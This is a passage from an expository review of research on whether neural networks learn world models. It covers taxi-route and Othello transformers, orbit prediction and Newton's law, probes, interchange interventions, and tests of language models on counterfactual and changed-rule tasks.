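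The shortest-route network handled detours much worse than the random-walk network. When random legal turns replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route network's choices, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half its turns were random, and 74 percent when three quarters were.

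Random walks pass through many situations that an efficient driver never encounters, which fits the argument that varied data leave fewer working shortcuts. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the random-walk network trained on 4.7 billion tokens, against 1.7 billion and 120 million for the others. But the researchers found a similar pattern in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the discs they trap. A network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately when the researchers forced detours.

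### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activity and concluded that its map was good after all. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could use this activity to tell, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also edited the activity to indicate a different intersection. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn was then correct for the new position in more than half of the trials. The activity also contained information about the streets. A probe, a simple predictor trained to read something from a network's internal activity, could identify where a turn would lead for 89 percent of legal moves.

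One explanation is that the network loses track of its position. Its codes for different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can take over. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal only somewhere else. The signal is weakest when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which rarely happened in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map started about 32 moves away.

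This affects the compression test too. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network's activity indicated the correct intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So a low score can mean that the rest of the ride is difficult, even if the network treats the two routes alike.

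This explanation is convincing for the random-walk network but not for the other two, where the same method could identify only 13 percent of intersections that reliably in one and 17 percent in the other. It also may not explain every failure, since boosting the signal for the correct position raised success on a detour test only from 63 to 72 percent.

A network may give bad directions because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position, and the remedies differ. If it has lost track of its position, training on longer rides might be enough. Changes to the network or its training can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains from making the networks deeper. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that new training objectives improved compression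 but slightly reduced precision in distinguishing states.

### Teaching a network something new

All these tests use the task the network was trained on. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues instead taught networks new tasks from a few examples and looked at how they generalised. If an Othello network keeps track of the board, and a few examples teach it to answer yes after a certain sequence of moves, it should also answer yes after any other sequence that leads to the same board. They called this method an inductive bias probe, but it uses only the network's outputs, so it isn't a probe in the sense above.

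One of their worlds is a line of five squares. A counter starts on square 1, and each move takes it left, takes it right or leaves it where it is. After training a network to predict moves, the researchers tested it like this:

1. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
2. Pick 100 sequences of moves, and give each the label of the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it further until it predicts the labels.
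4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Start again with new labels and a fresh copy, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The examples may leave some squares unlabelled, so a single prediction often can't be called right or wrong. What matters is which sequences tend to get the same prediction. Take these four:

- a: right, stay (ends on square 2)
- b: stay, right (ends on square 2)
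- c: right, right (ends on square 3)
- d: right, right, stay (ends on square 3)

Here is what four copies of two imaginary networks might predict for a, b, c and d:

| Copy | Network that tracks the square | Network that goes by the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The probe gives a score for respecting states and a score for distinguishing them:

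respecting = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The network that tracks the square always gives a and b the same prediction, and does the same for c and d, so it scores 1 for respecting states. Sequences that end on different squares get the same prediction half the time, as random labels should produce, so it scores 1/2 for distinguishing states. The network that goes by the last move treats a like d and b like c. Its predictions agree for half of the same-state pairs and three quarters of the different-state pairs, so it scores 1/2 and 1/4.

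Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The network that tracks the square scores 1 on both, and the other scores 0 and 1/2. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score for respecting states, and one that answers at random gets a perfect score for distinguishing them.

On the five-square line, a real transformer predicted only legal moves, but it scored just 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

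### Accurate orbits, absurd forces

For their main experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, which came to 20 billion tokens. On held-out systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a set of predictions accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

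Masses, positions and velocities vary continuously, so two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state. The researchers therefore used a more general version of their probe, which measures whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions after fine-tuning. The predictions often differed for orbits in similar states, and were sometimes similar for orbits in very different states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational forces. In Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to describe its predictions.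 The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three left out distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple method that had access to the true states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. A simpler reading is that no short formula fits that function, so the search returned whichever one fit each sample best. Either way, the predictions didn't follow an inverse-square law.

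A light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so nobody could work out m₁ from the positions. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The network still did badly in the test on our own solar system, even though scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1 had removed the planet's mass from the problem.

### Boards with the same legal moves

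The researchers tested five kinds of network on Othello, and all of them chose legal moves at least 99 percent of the time. They compared each with a network of the same design that started fine-tuning from random parameters.

| Network | Respecting states, untrained | Respecting states, trained | Distinguishing states, untrained | Distinguishing states, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
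| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on 20 million games made most of the networks better at treating identical boards alike, but made all of them worse at distinguishing different boards. The transformer did not improve at the first task and became much worse at the second.

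This is partly because two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves gains little by telling them apart. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing such boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When networks were fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board, even their incorrect reconstructions often allowed the same moves as the true board.

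The networks may still have learned more about the board than these low scores reflect. Training on games made all five kinds of network more accurate on three more natural tasks. On one of these, saying which player has more discs, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75 to 96 percent. The probe may be too harsh because its labels are random. A network that keeps perfect track of the board might still give the same answer for two boards that differ by one disc. That is a sensible guess in most tasks, but it lowers the score for distinguishing states.

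In the taxi network, grouping coexists with a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues found that its codes for intersections with the same legal moves were similar but still differed enough to distinguish almost every intersection. They argue that the grouping helps, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. Researchers have also changed an Othello network's moves by editing the board position encoded in its activity, which would be hard if the network encoded only the legal moves.

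### A network that computes forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn, Surya Ganguli and Andreas Tolias argue that the orbit network failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. When training starts, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly.

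Other networks used ordinary continuous coordinates instead of bins. Their small errors built up as they predicted further ahead, sometimes until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, they predicted orbits better than the networks with bins.

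They also varied the context, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Then they trained probes to look for the force on the planet and the measurements that define its ellipse.

| Context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to work like Kepler when it has a long context, fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve, and like Newton when the context is short.

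Newton's second law explains why. If x(t) is the planet's position at time t, and Δt is a short time step, then approximately:

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The terms 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) give the position the planet would reach if it kept going in a straight line at the same speed. The rest depends on its acceleration, a(t), which is the force on it divided by its mass. To predict the next position accurately from only the last two, a network has to compute something very close to the force.

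Liu and colleagues say that their changes require little knowledge of the law. That is fair for continuous coordinates and noise, which would suit many physical processes. But they chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. Someone studying an unfamiliar process wouldn't know how much of the past to hide, and using prediction accuracy to decide would have led them to choose too long a context. The long-context networks made smaller errors because an ellipse fitted to many noisy positions is more reliable than a force computed from two.

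The simulated world was also simpler, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed. The force depended only on the planet's position, so the experiment can't show whether the network would be right about a sun with twice the mass.

The two studies also measure different things, so a network could pass one test and fail the other. Liu and colleagues showed that a probe can read the force from a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses such quantities when it learns a new task.

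### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original orbit network had learned something about force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment and tested the network on 50 sets of orbits outside its training distribution. When they kept its parameters fixed and trained a linear probe on its activity, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network. Fine-tuning had weakened the information about speed and distance in the network's activity but not the information about mass.

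Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of a supernova, all the networks were poor at predicting the explosion, and probes found little information about its energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. A researcher who saw only that figure might have thought the network already understood the physics, when it had learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

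Internò and colleagues blame the damage on narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system. But the nonsensical formulas came from a network fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with suns of many different masses, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation.

A correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for an inverse-square law than it sounds. If the sun's mass is fixed and the planets' distances r from it are spread evenly between 1 and 3 units, the correlation between r and 1/r² is −0.91, so a probe that picked up only distance would do just as well. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula to describe their probe and found a 1/r² term, but the formula also included a leftover function of distance and mass that they treat as noise. The R² of 0.999 in the two-position network is much harder to explain by distance alone,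 which would give only about 0.84 in this example.

The fine-tuning result matters even if the original network contained good information about force, because people often adapt foundation models that way. The result would then reflect the adaptation as well as the network. Gentler methods may preserve more of that information. When Internò and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the correlation was 0.65.

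### Language models and the force of gravity

Large language models have an advantage over the orbit network, because their training text includes Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models on them. For each of five solar systems, a model got 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but called the forces "outcomes".

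Most of the predictions were poor, even though anyone who guesses that the outcomes follow an inverse-square law can fill in the whole table from one known value. In the published example, the squared distance is 728 at the first position with a known outcome and 657 at the last position, so the outcome should be about 11 percent higher at the last position. The models may have missed the law, or recognised it and made mistakes while writing out hundreds of numbers.

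Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with newer models. The closest thing is a harder test, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which put eleven language models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In some, for instance, the force between particles periodically reverses, or invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The models could choose where to release test particles, watch how they moved, propose a law and have a program fit its parameters. To pass, a model had to predict the paths of new particles accurately and explain the law. Another language model marked the explanations using criteria written by experts.

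The strongest models passed about half the worlds, and they consistently failed when they had to discover something hidden, such as an extra kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues infer from this that it tended to fit the data without changing its idea of how the world worked. Discovering a strange new law is still much harder than recognising the most famous one in physics, so models that can discover such laws in half of these worlds would probably do better on the force task than the 2025 models did, at least if they could run experiments and fit formulas in the same way.

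## What do interventions inside a network show?

A probe could read the force on a planet almost perfectly from the orbit network with a short context, but that doesn't show that the network used the force to predict where the planet would go. A network that adds three numbers could have a spare unit that computes the sum of the first two but has no connection to anything after it. A probe would read that sum perfectly, yet deleting the unit wouldn't change any answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar small network to show that probes can't measure what effect a piece of internal activity has. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output.

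### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to compute something the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these random tags from text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

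| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes seem equally good on the real task, but the second could memorise almost anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. A control score therefore measures how well a probe memorises words, and a probe could still learn a real task without memorising.

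A probe may also score well because simple features of the input predict the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared published probes with predictions from such features. Researchers had reported that probes could read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but a classifier that only counted words and phrases in the conversation scored 92 to 98 percent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these traits, so the probes' high scores don't show whether the chatbot represented them. Probes for the locations of places around the world recovered more than the input features could predict. Fragments of the places' names accounted for 61 percent of the variation in their coordinates, and the probes recovered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the rest.

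### Two predictions that failed

If networks stored only what they needed to predict the next token, a successful probe would be better evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds. In 2026, a researcher tested whether small transformers store only what they need, and published predictions before training them.

One network learned to continue paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current square and the goal but not on where the path began. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe would identify the starting square at most 10 percentage points more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one. The gap was 15 points, with 20 percent accuracy for the trained network and 5 percent for the untrained one.

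The researcher then proposed that transformers copy early tokens forward whether or not they need them, but compute only the quantities they need. In the next test, on web server logs, a probe could read the size of the first request in a session, as predicted. But it could also read a running count of large responses, which the network would have had to compute. The gap was 29 points, and it was still 22 after the researcher controlled for each token's position in the session.

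Position is a common confounder for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for it by shuffling the correct labels among states at the same position and checking that the probe's score drops.

The published thresholds made it hard to explain the failures away, and the researcher weakened the hypothesis after each one. But the second failure is ambiguous, because a session with many large responses so far may well have more to come, and the count would then help predict the next token. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the count by changing the stored value and checking whether the predictions change.

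### Changing the board

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as F4, with no mention of a board or rules. In new games, the move the network ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that begin at C5, which make up a quarter of possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 percent, so the copy can't simply have memorised games.

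A nonlinear probe read the squares of the board with an error rate of 1.7 percent in the best layer, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the board:

1. Run the network on the start of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. Pick a square and adjust the activity until the probe reports a different disc there.
3. Repeat the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers partly restore the original board.
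4. Compare the network's favourite moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The researchers compared the network's most probable moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, taking the top eight if eight were legal. They counted as errors both the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it. Across 1,000 positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors and the edited network averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

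These edits severely test the claim that the network uses its representation of the board. If they had merely disrupted the network, the moves it ranked highest would hardly ever have been the legal moves for a board absent from its training data.

Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that those probes did badly because they classified discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Editing also became simpler, because adding a fixed direction to the activity in each layer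 was enough to flip a disc. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Garg's comparison supports the correction. Someone who remembered which player placed each disc but never flipped any would get 80 percent of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74 percent right, while the probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99 percent. So a low probe score may mean only that researchers described the quantity in the wrong terms.

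### How much of the network does the board explain?

According to the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this account incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that a simpler method may work when few squares are empty. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board still changed the moves correctly in endgames, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods.

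In 2024 researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT works out the board using many local rules, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. One neuron they traced responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1 percent by move 58, even though its most probable move is almost always legal.

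The result has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. But being able to read the board from a network doesn't guarantee that the network will play well in unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues' probe was right about 91 percent of squares in a network trained on championship games, yet a similar network failed Vafa and colleagues' detour test.

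### Swapping activity between runs

Geiger and colleagues' method, the interchange intervention, can test a whole algorithm. An experimenter runs a network on one input, replaces the activity in one part of it with that part's activity from a run on a second input, and lets the network finish.

Suppose the network that adds three numbers first computes S, the sum of the first two, stores S in a particular place, and then adds the third number. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If this is right, inserting the activity from that place into the same place during a run on (1, 2, 3) should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

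An answer of 12 would show that the place matters, but it wouldn't show that the place stores S. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Another swap can tell the possibilities apart:

| What the place stores | Output with activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activity from (7, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 11 |
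| Second + third | 12 | 7 |
| First + third | 12 | 14 |
| First only | 9 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

For inputs (x, y, z) and (x′, y′, z′), the hypothesis is that the output after the swap is always x′ + y′ + z. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million swaps. If the hypothesis holds for all of them, and similar swaps show that another place stores the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means we can match each variable in the algorithm to a separate part of the network, so that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

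Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's. It can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that is right on all four possible inputs. There are 32 ways to swap one of its two stored variables between inputs, and the network's output matches the algorithm's in only 26 of them, or 81.25 percent.

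A score also needs a baseline. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7 percent of the time, so a network would still score 6.7 percent if swaps at the supposed place for S had no effect on its output. Experimenters can also try swaps that shouldn't change the output. If we insert the activity from (2, 1, 9), S is still 3 and the output should stay at 6. If it changes, the place contains something besides S. Experimenters can also run the same swaps at other places, or on an untrained network, where the hypothesis should fail.

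Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the addition example on GPT-2 small, a language model that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Networks often spread a quantity over many units, so the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the activity instead of particular units (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023).

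Up to layer 4, the network stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it stored only their total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the sum of any other pair, but no pair matched well on all inputs. The network seems to add in different ways for different inputs, without a clear step at which it stores an intermediate sum. The hypothesis that it stores the sum of all three numbers got a perfect score in every layer, but this result is trivial because an intervention that replaces everything that determines the answer will always change the answer accordingly.

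In Geiger and colleagues' main test, which was harder, networks had to judge whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, got 88 percent right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree of logical steps used to generate the correct answers. An LSTM got 46 percent right and showed no sign of that structure.

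### Can a wrong explanation pass?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation, and in every case more than one passed the tests. Different sub-networks reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms matched the same network under interchange interventions.

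Using more kinds of test can help distinguish between rival explanations of a network. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a small network in which several sub-networks tied on two tests: whether each was enough to produce the behaviour, and whether changing it removed the behaviour. One sub-network scored higher than the others when the tests also measured the effect of everything outside it, but versions of it with different connections still tied. When rival explanations imply different results for an intervention, experimenters can try it, as Khanzadeh and colleagues did. Choosing between explanations that imply the same result for every intervention doesn't change predictions of what the network will do. In large networks, nobody can list all the rival explanations, so even when one scores highly, an unknown number of others remain possible.

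A match between an algorithm and a network can also come from the method researchers use to find it. Suppose one layer of the adding network holds the inputs in three units, as (1, 2, 3), and later layers add them up. No unit has computed S, but we could describe the layer with three new coordinates: first + second, second, and third. In these coordinates, the same activity is (3, 2, 3). Setting the first coordinate to 9 gives (9, 2, 3), which is (7, 2, 3) in the original units, and the network outputs 12. This works for every swap, provided the later layers can add any numbers.

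Much more complicated translations are possible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if researchers may use any translation. In its experiments, language models with random parameters got perfect scores for interchange intervention accuracy even though they couldn't do the task. A high score therefore means little unless researchers limit the translations in advance and have some reason to think that networks encode information that way. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but this restriction is not always enough. Running the same search on an untrained network is a good check, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang gave their probes random tags.

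Edits can also put a network into a state that it would never enter in normal use. With the new coordinates for the adding network, inserting S = 18 from (9, 9, 6) into a run on (1, 0, 3) sets the first unit to 18, although that unit normally never exceeds 9. The network's behavior in that state may reveal little about how it usually works. Interchange interventions on whole units reduce this problem because each unit's value comes from a real run, but the combination of values can still be new.

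The Othello edits are open to the same worry, since researchers usually apply them in several layers at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives a good reason for this. It compares the network's activity to scratch paper on which many layers write and read the board, so a change in one layer may not reach every place that matters. But Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), who edited all eight layers in *MetaOthello*, acknowledge that this intervention may be stronger than necessary.

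### Selective edits in a simulated world

One remedy is to show that equally large but irrelevant edits don't have the same effect. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) did this with a network that predicts how two discs move and collide in a box. At each step, 192 numbers summarise what the network has seen so far. To simulate a sudden change in one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity, they edited these numbers once, let the network predict the next 12 steps without further help, and compared its predictions with the simulator's results.

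To find out how to edit the network, Liu and Chen showed it 1,024 pairs of cases that differed only in such a change and recorded how its activity differed. Edits that used only one or two directions in the activity weren't good enough, but edits that used four were. They then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to three newly trained networks, having decided in advance that at least two had to pass. Two did, while the third passed in cases with collisions but failed in those without, where only 71 percent of its predictions met all the criteria.

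Random edits of the same size failed on all three networks, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong time didn't produce the intended path either. Edits meant to change a disc's position instead of its velocity didn't pass the comparison with irrelevant edits. Without that comparison, the researchers might have mistaken an improvement in the predicted path for success.

The same four directions also worked when both parts of a disc's velocity changed at once, although the researchers had derived the edits from changes to one part at a time. About 90 percent of these predictions met the criteria, against 97 percent when the network received the changed disc directly as input. This is impressive for one small edit, but the training data had included paths with single velocity changes. The experiment shows that the network can predict a disc's path after such a change is made to its internal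 activity, but not whether a network trained only on ordinary paths could do so.

### A correct explanation of a mistaken network

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that large language models build world models, and linked this to understanding the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the edits establish the narrower claim that a network acquired a representation of the board and used it to predict moves. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on what else understanding requires.

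A network's data can also differ from the world. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on variants of Othello, including one where a move flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line. Probes could read the board in this game too. In a network trained on both this variant and ordinary Othello, directions that encoded the board in one game could edit the board in the other almost as well. So a network trained only on the variant could have a board that researchers can read and edit, but still be wrong about ordinary Othello whenever a move captured three discs in a line. Nothing inside the network would reveal this mistake, which we can recognize because we know the rules of Othello.

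For wheat, nobody has a known set of rules to check the network against. Suppose researchers used every control they could think of and found that the seed company's network computes formula B, in which nitrogen reduces the harvest. They would be right about the network, even though extra nitrogen actually makes the wheat grow better. The company would still learn from the finding which of the network's predictions to test before the government's order took effect.

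## Does success at new tasks prove a world model?

Few outsiders can edit the internal activity of the leading language models, because the companies that make them usually share only the outputs. But anyone can give a model a task that it probably hasn't practised. The model should fail if it has only memorised answers and succeed if it has learned how the answers come about. Some researchers have tried to prove that any agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve goals) must have a model of its environment if it succeeds at enough different tasks.

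### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which groups numbers by nines instead of tens, the same digits add up to 100. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The carried 1, the 2 and the 6 also make nine, so we write another 0 and carry 1 again. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but having memorised ordinary sums doesn't help with the second.

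In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to 11 tasks, pairing the usual version of each with versions that changed a rule. In their version of chess, knights and bishops swap starting positions. Their programming language is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

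A model could also fail because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore asked easier questions whose answers depend on the rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If a model gets these right but the sums wrong, it has understood the instruction at least superficially, and its mistakes are probably in the addition.

The models in this study are long out of date. The drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence of memorising than it may seem, because most people would make more mistakes in base 9 too.

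### Recall, instructions and discovery

A model that answers 89 when asked for 27 + 62 may be recalling the sum from its training text. If we tell it to use base 9 and it answers 100, it has followed a rule that we stated. To test whether it can learn the rule from data, we would give it examples such as 27 + 62 = 100 and 14 + 15 = 30, without mentioning base 9, and ask for 35 + 46. The answer is 82 in base 9 and 81 in base 10.

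When a prompt states the rule, success shows only that the model can use structure it was given. This ability is valuable, since a model that has it could apply Newton's laws to a sun with twice the mass, but it is little evidence that the model could have found those laws in a table of planetary positions. Even in the test with examples, the model may only have to recognise base 9, which a large language model's training text surely describes somewhere. A stricter test would use randomly generated rules.

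### Questions about what would have happened

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that a sum in base 9 is an intervention on the base, not a counterfactual in the sense used in causal inference. A model can do the sum without inferring anything hidden. Their own questions require abduction, because the model must infer a hidden input.

In one of them, trays of food for an office lunch cost $68 each, with 14 percent off, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays came to $353.88, and the task is to work out what 11 would have cost. Without the fees, six trays cost $350.88, so the fees came to $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. The interventional version of the question includes the fee.

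| Model | Accuracy with the fee stated | Accuracy with the fee hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 69% |

Vashishtha and colleagues also used short computer programs with a hidden input. Strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25 to 40 percent less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones.

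Part of this gap comes from difficulties unrelated to understanding counterfactuals. The hidden fee adds a calculation, which gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Working out a program's input from its output can also be much harder than running the program, and some questions had several correct answers, all of which the model had to list for full marks. A fairer comparison would include questions that ask only for the hidden input. The researchers did have o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning, with separate marks for the plan and the calculations. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 calculated more accurately but didn't plan better, which supports the view that abduction was a real weakness.

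Training Qwen2.5-7B on programs with if-else conditions reduced the weakness. When the model learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, its score on new if-else programs rose from 14 to 59 percent, but its score on programs with loops fell from 3 to 2 percent. When it learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers, it scored 68 percent on new if-else programs and 8 percent on programs with loops. The model trained by reinforcement also improved on word problems like the one about lunch, although it had trained only on code.

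A low score may also reflect how researchers asked the question. Chen, Singh and colleagues wrote 1,200 yes-or-no questions for *CounterBench* about chains of causes with nonsense names such as "Ziklo", so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. GPT-4o got 53 percent right, barely better than chance. When the researchers gave it a procedure of abduction, intervention and prediction, followed by a check of the result, it got 89 percent. DeepSeek-V3 went from 52 to 92 percent. The first scores therefore didn't show that the models were incapable of such reasoning, but the later scores are mostly evidence that they could follow a good method, since the researchers supplied it. Vashishtha and colleagues add that questions like these state all the causal links, so a model can answer by changing one event and working forward.

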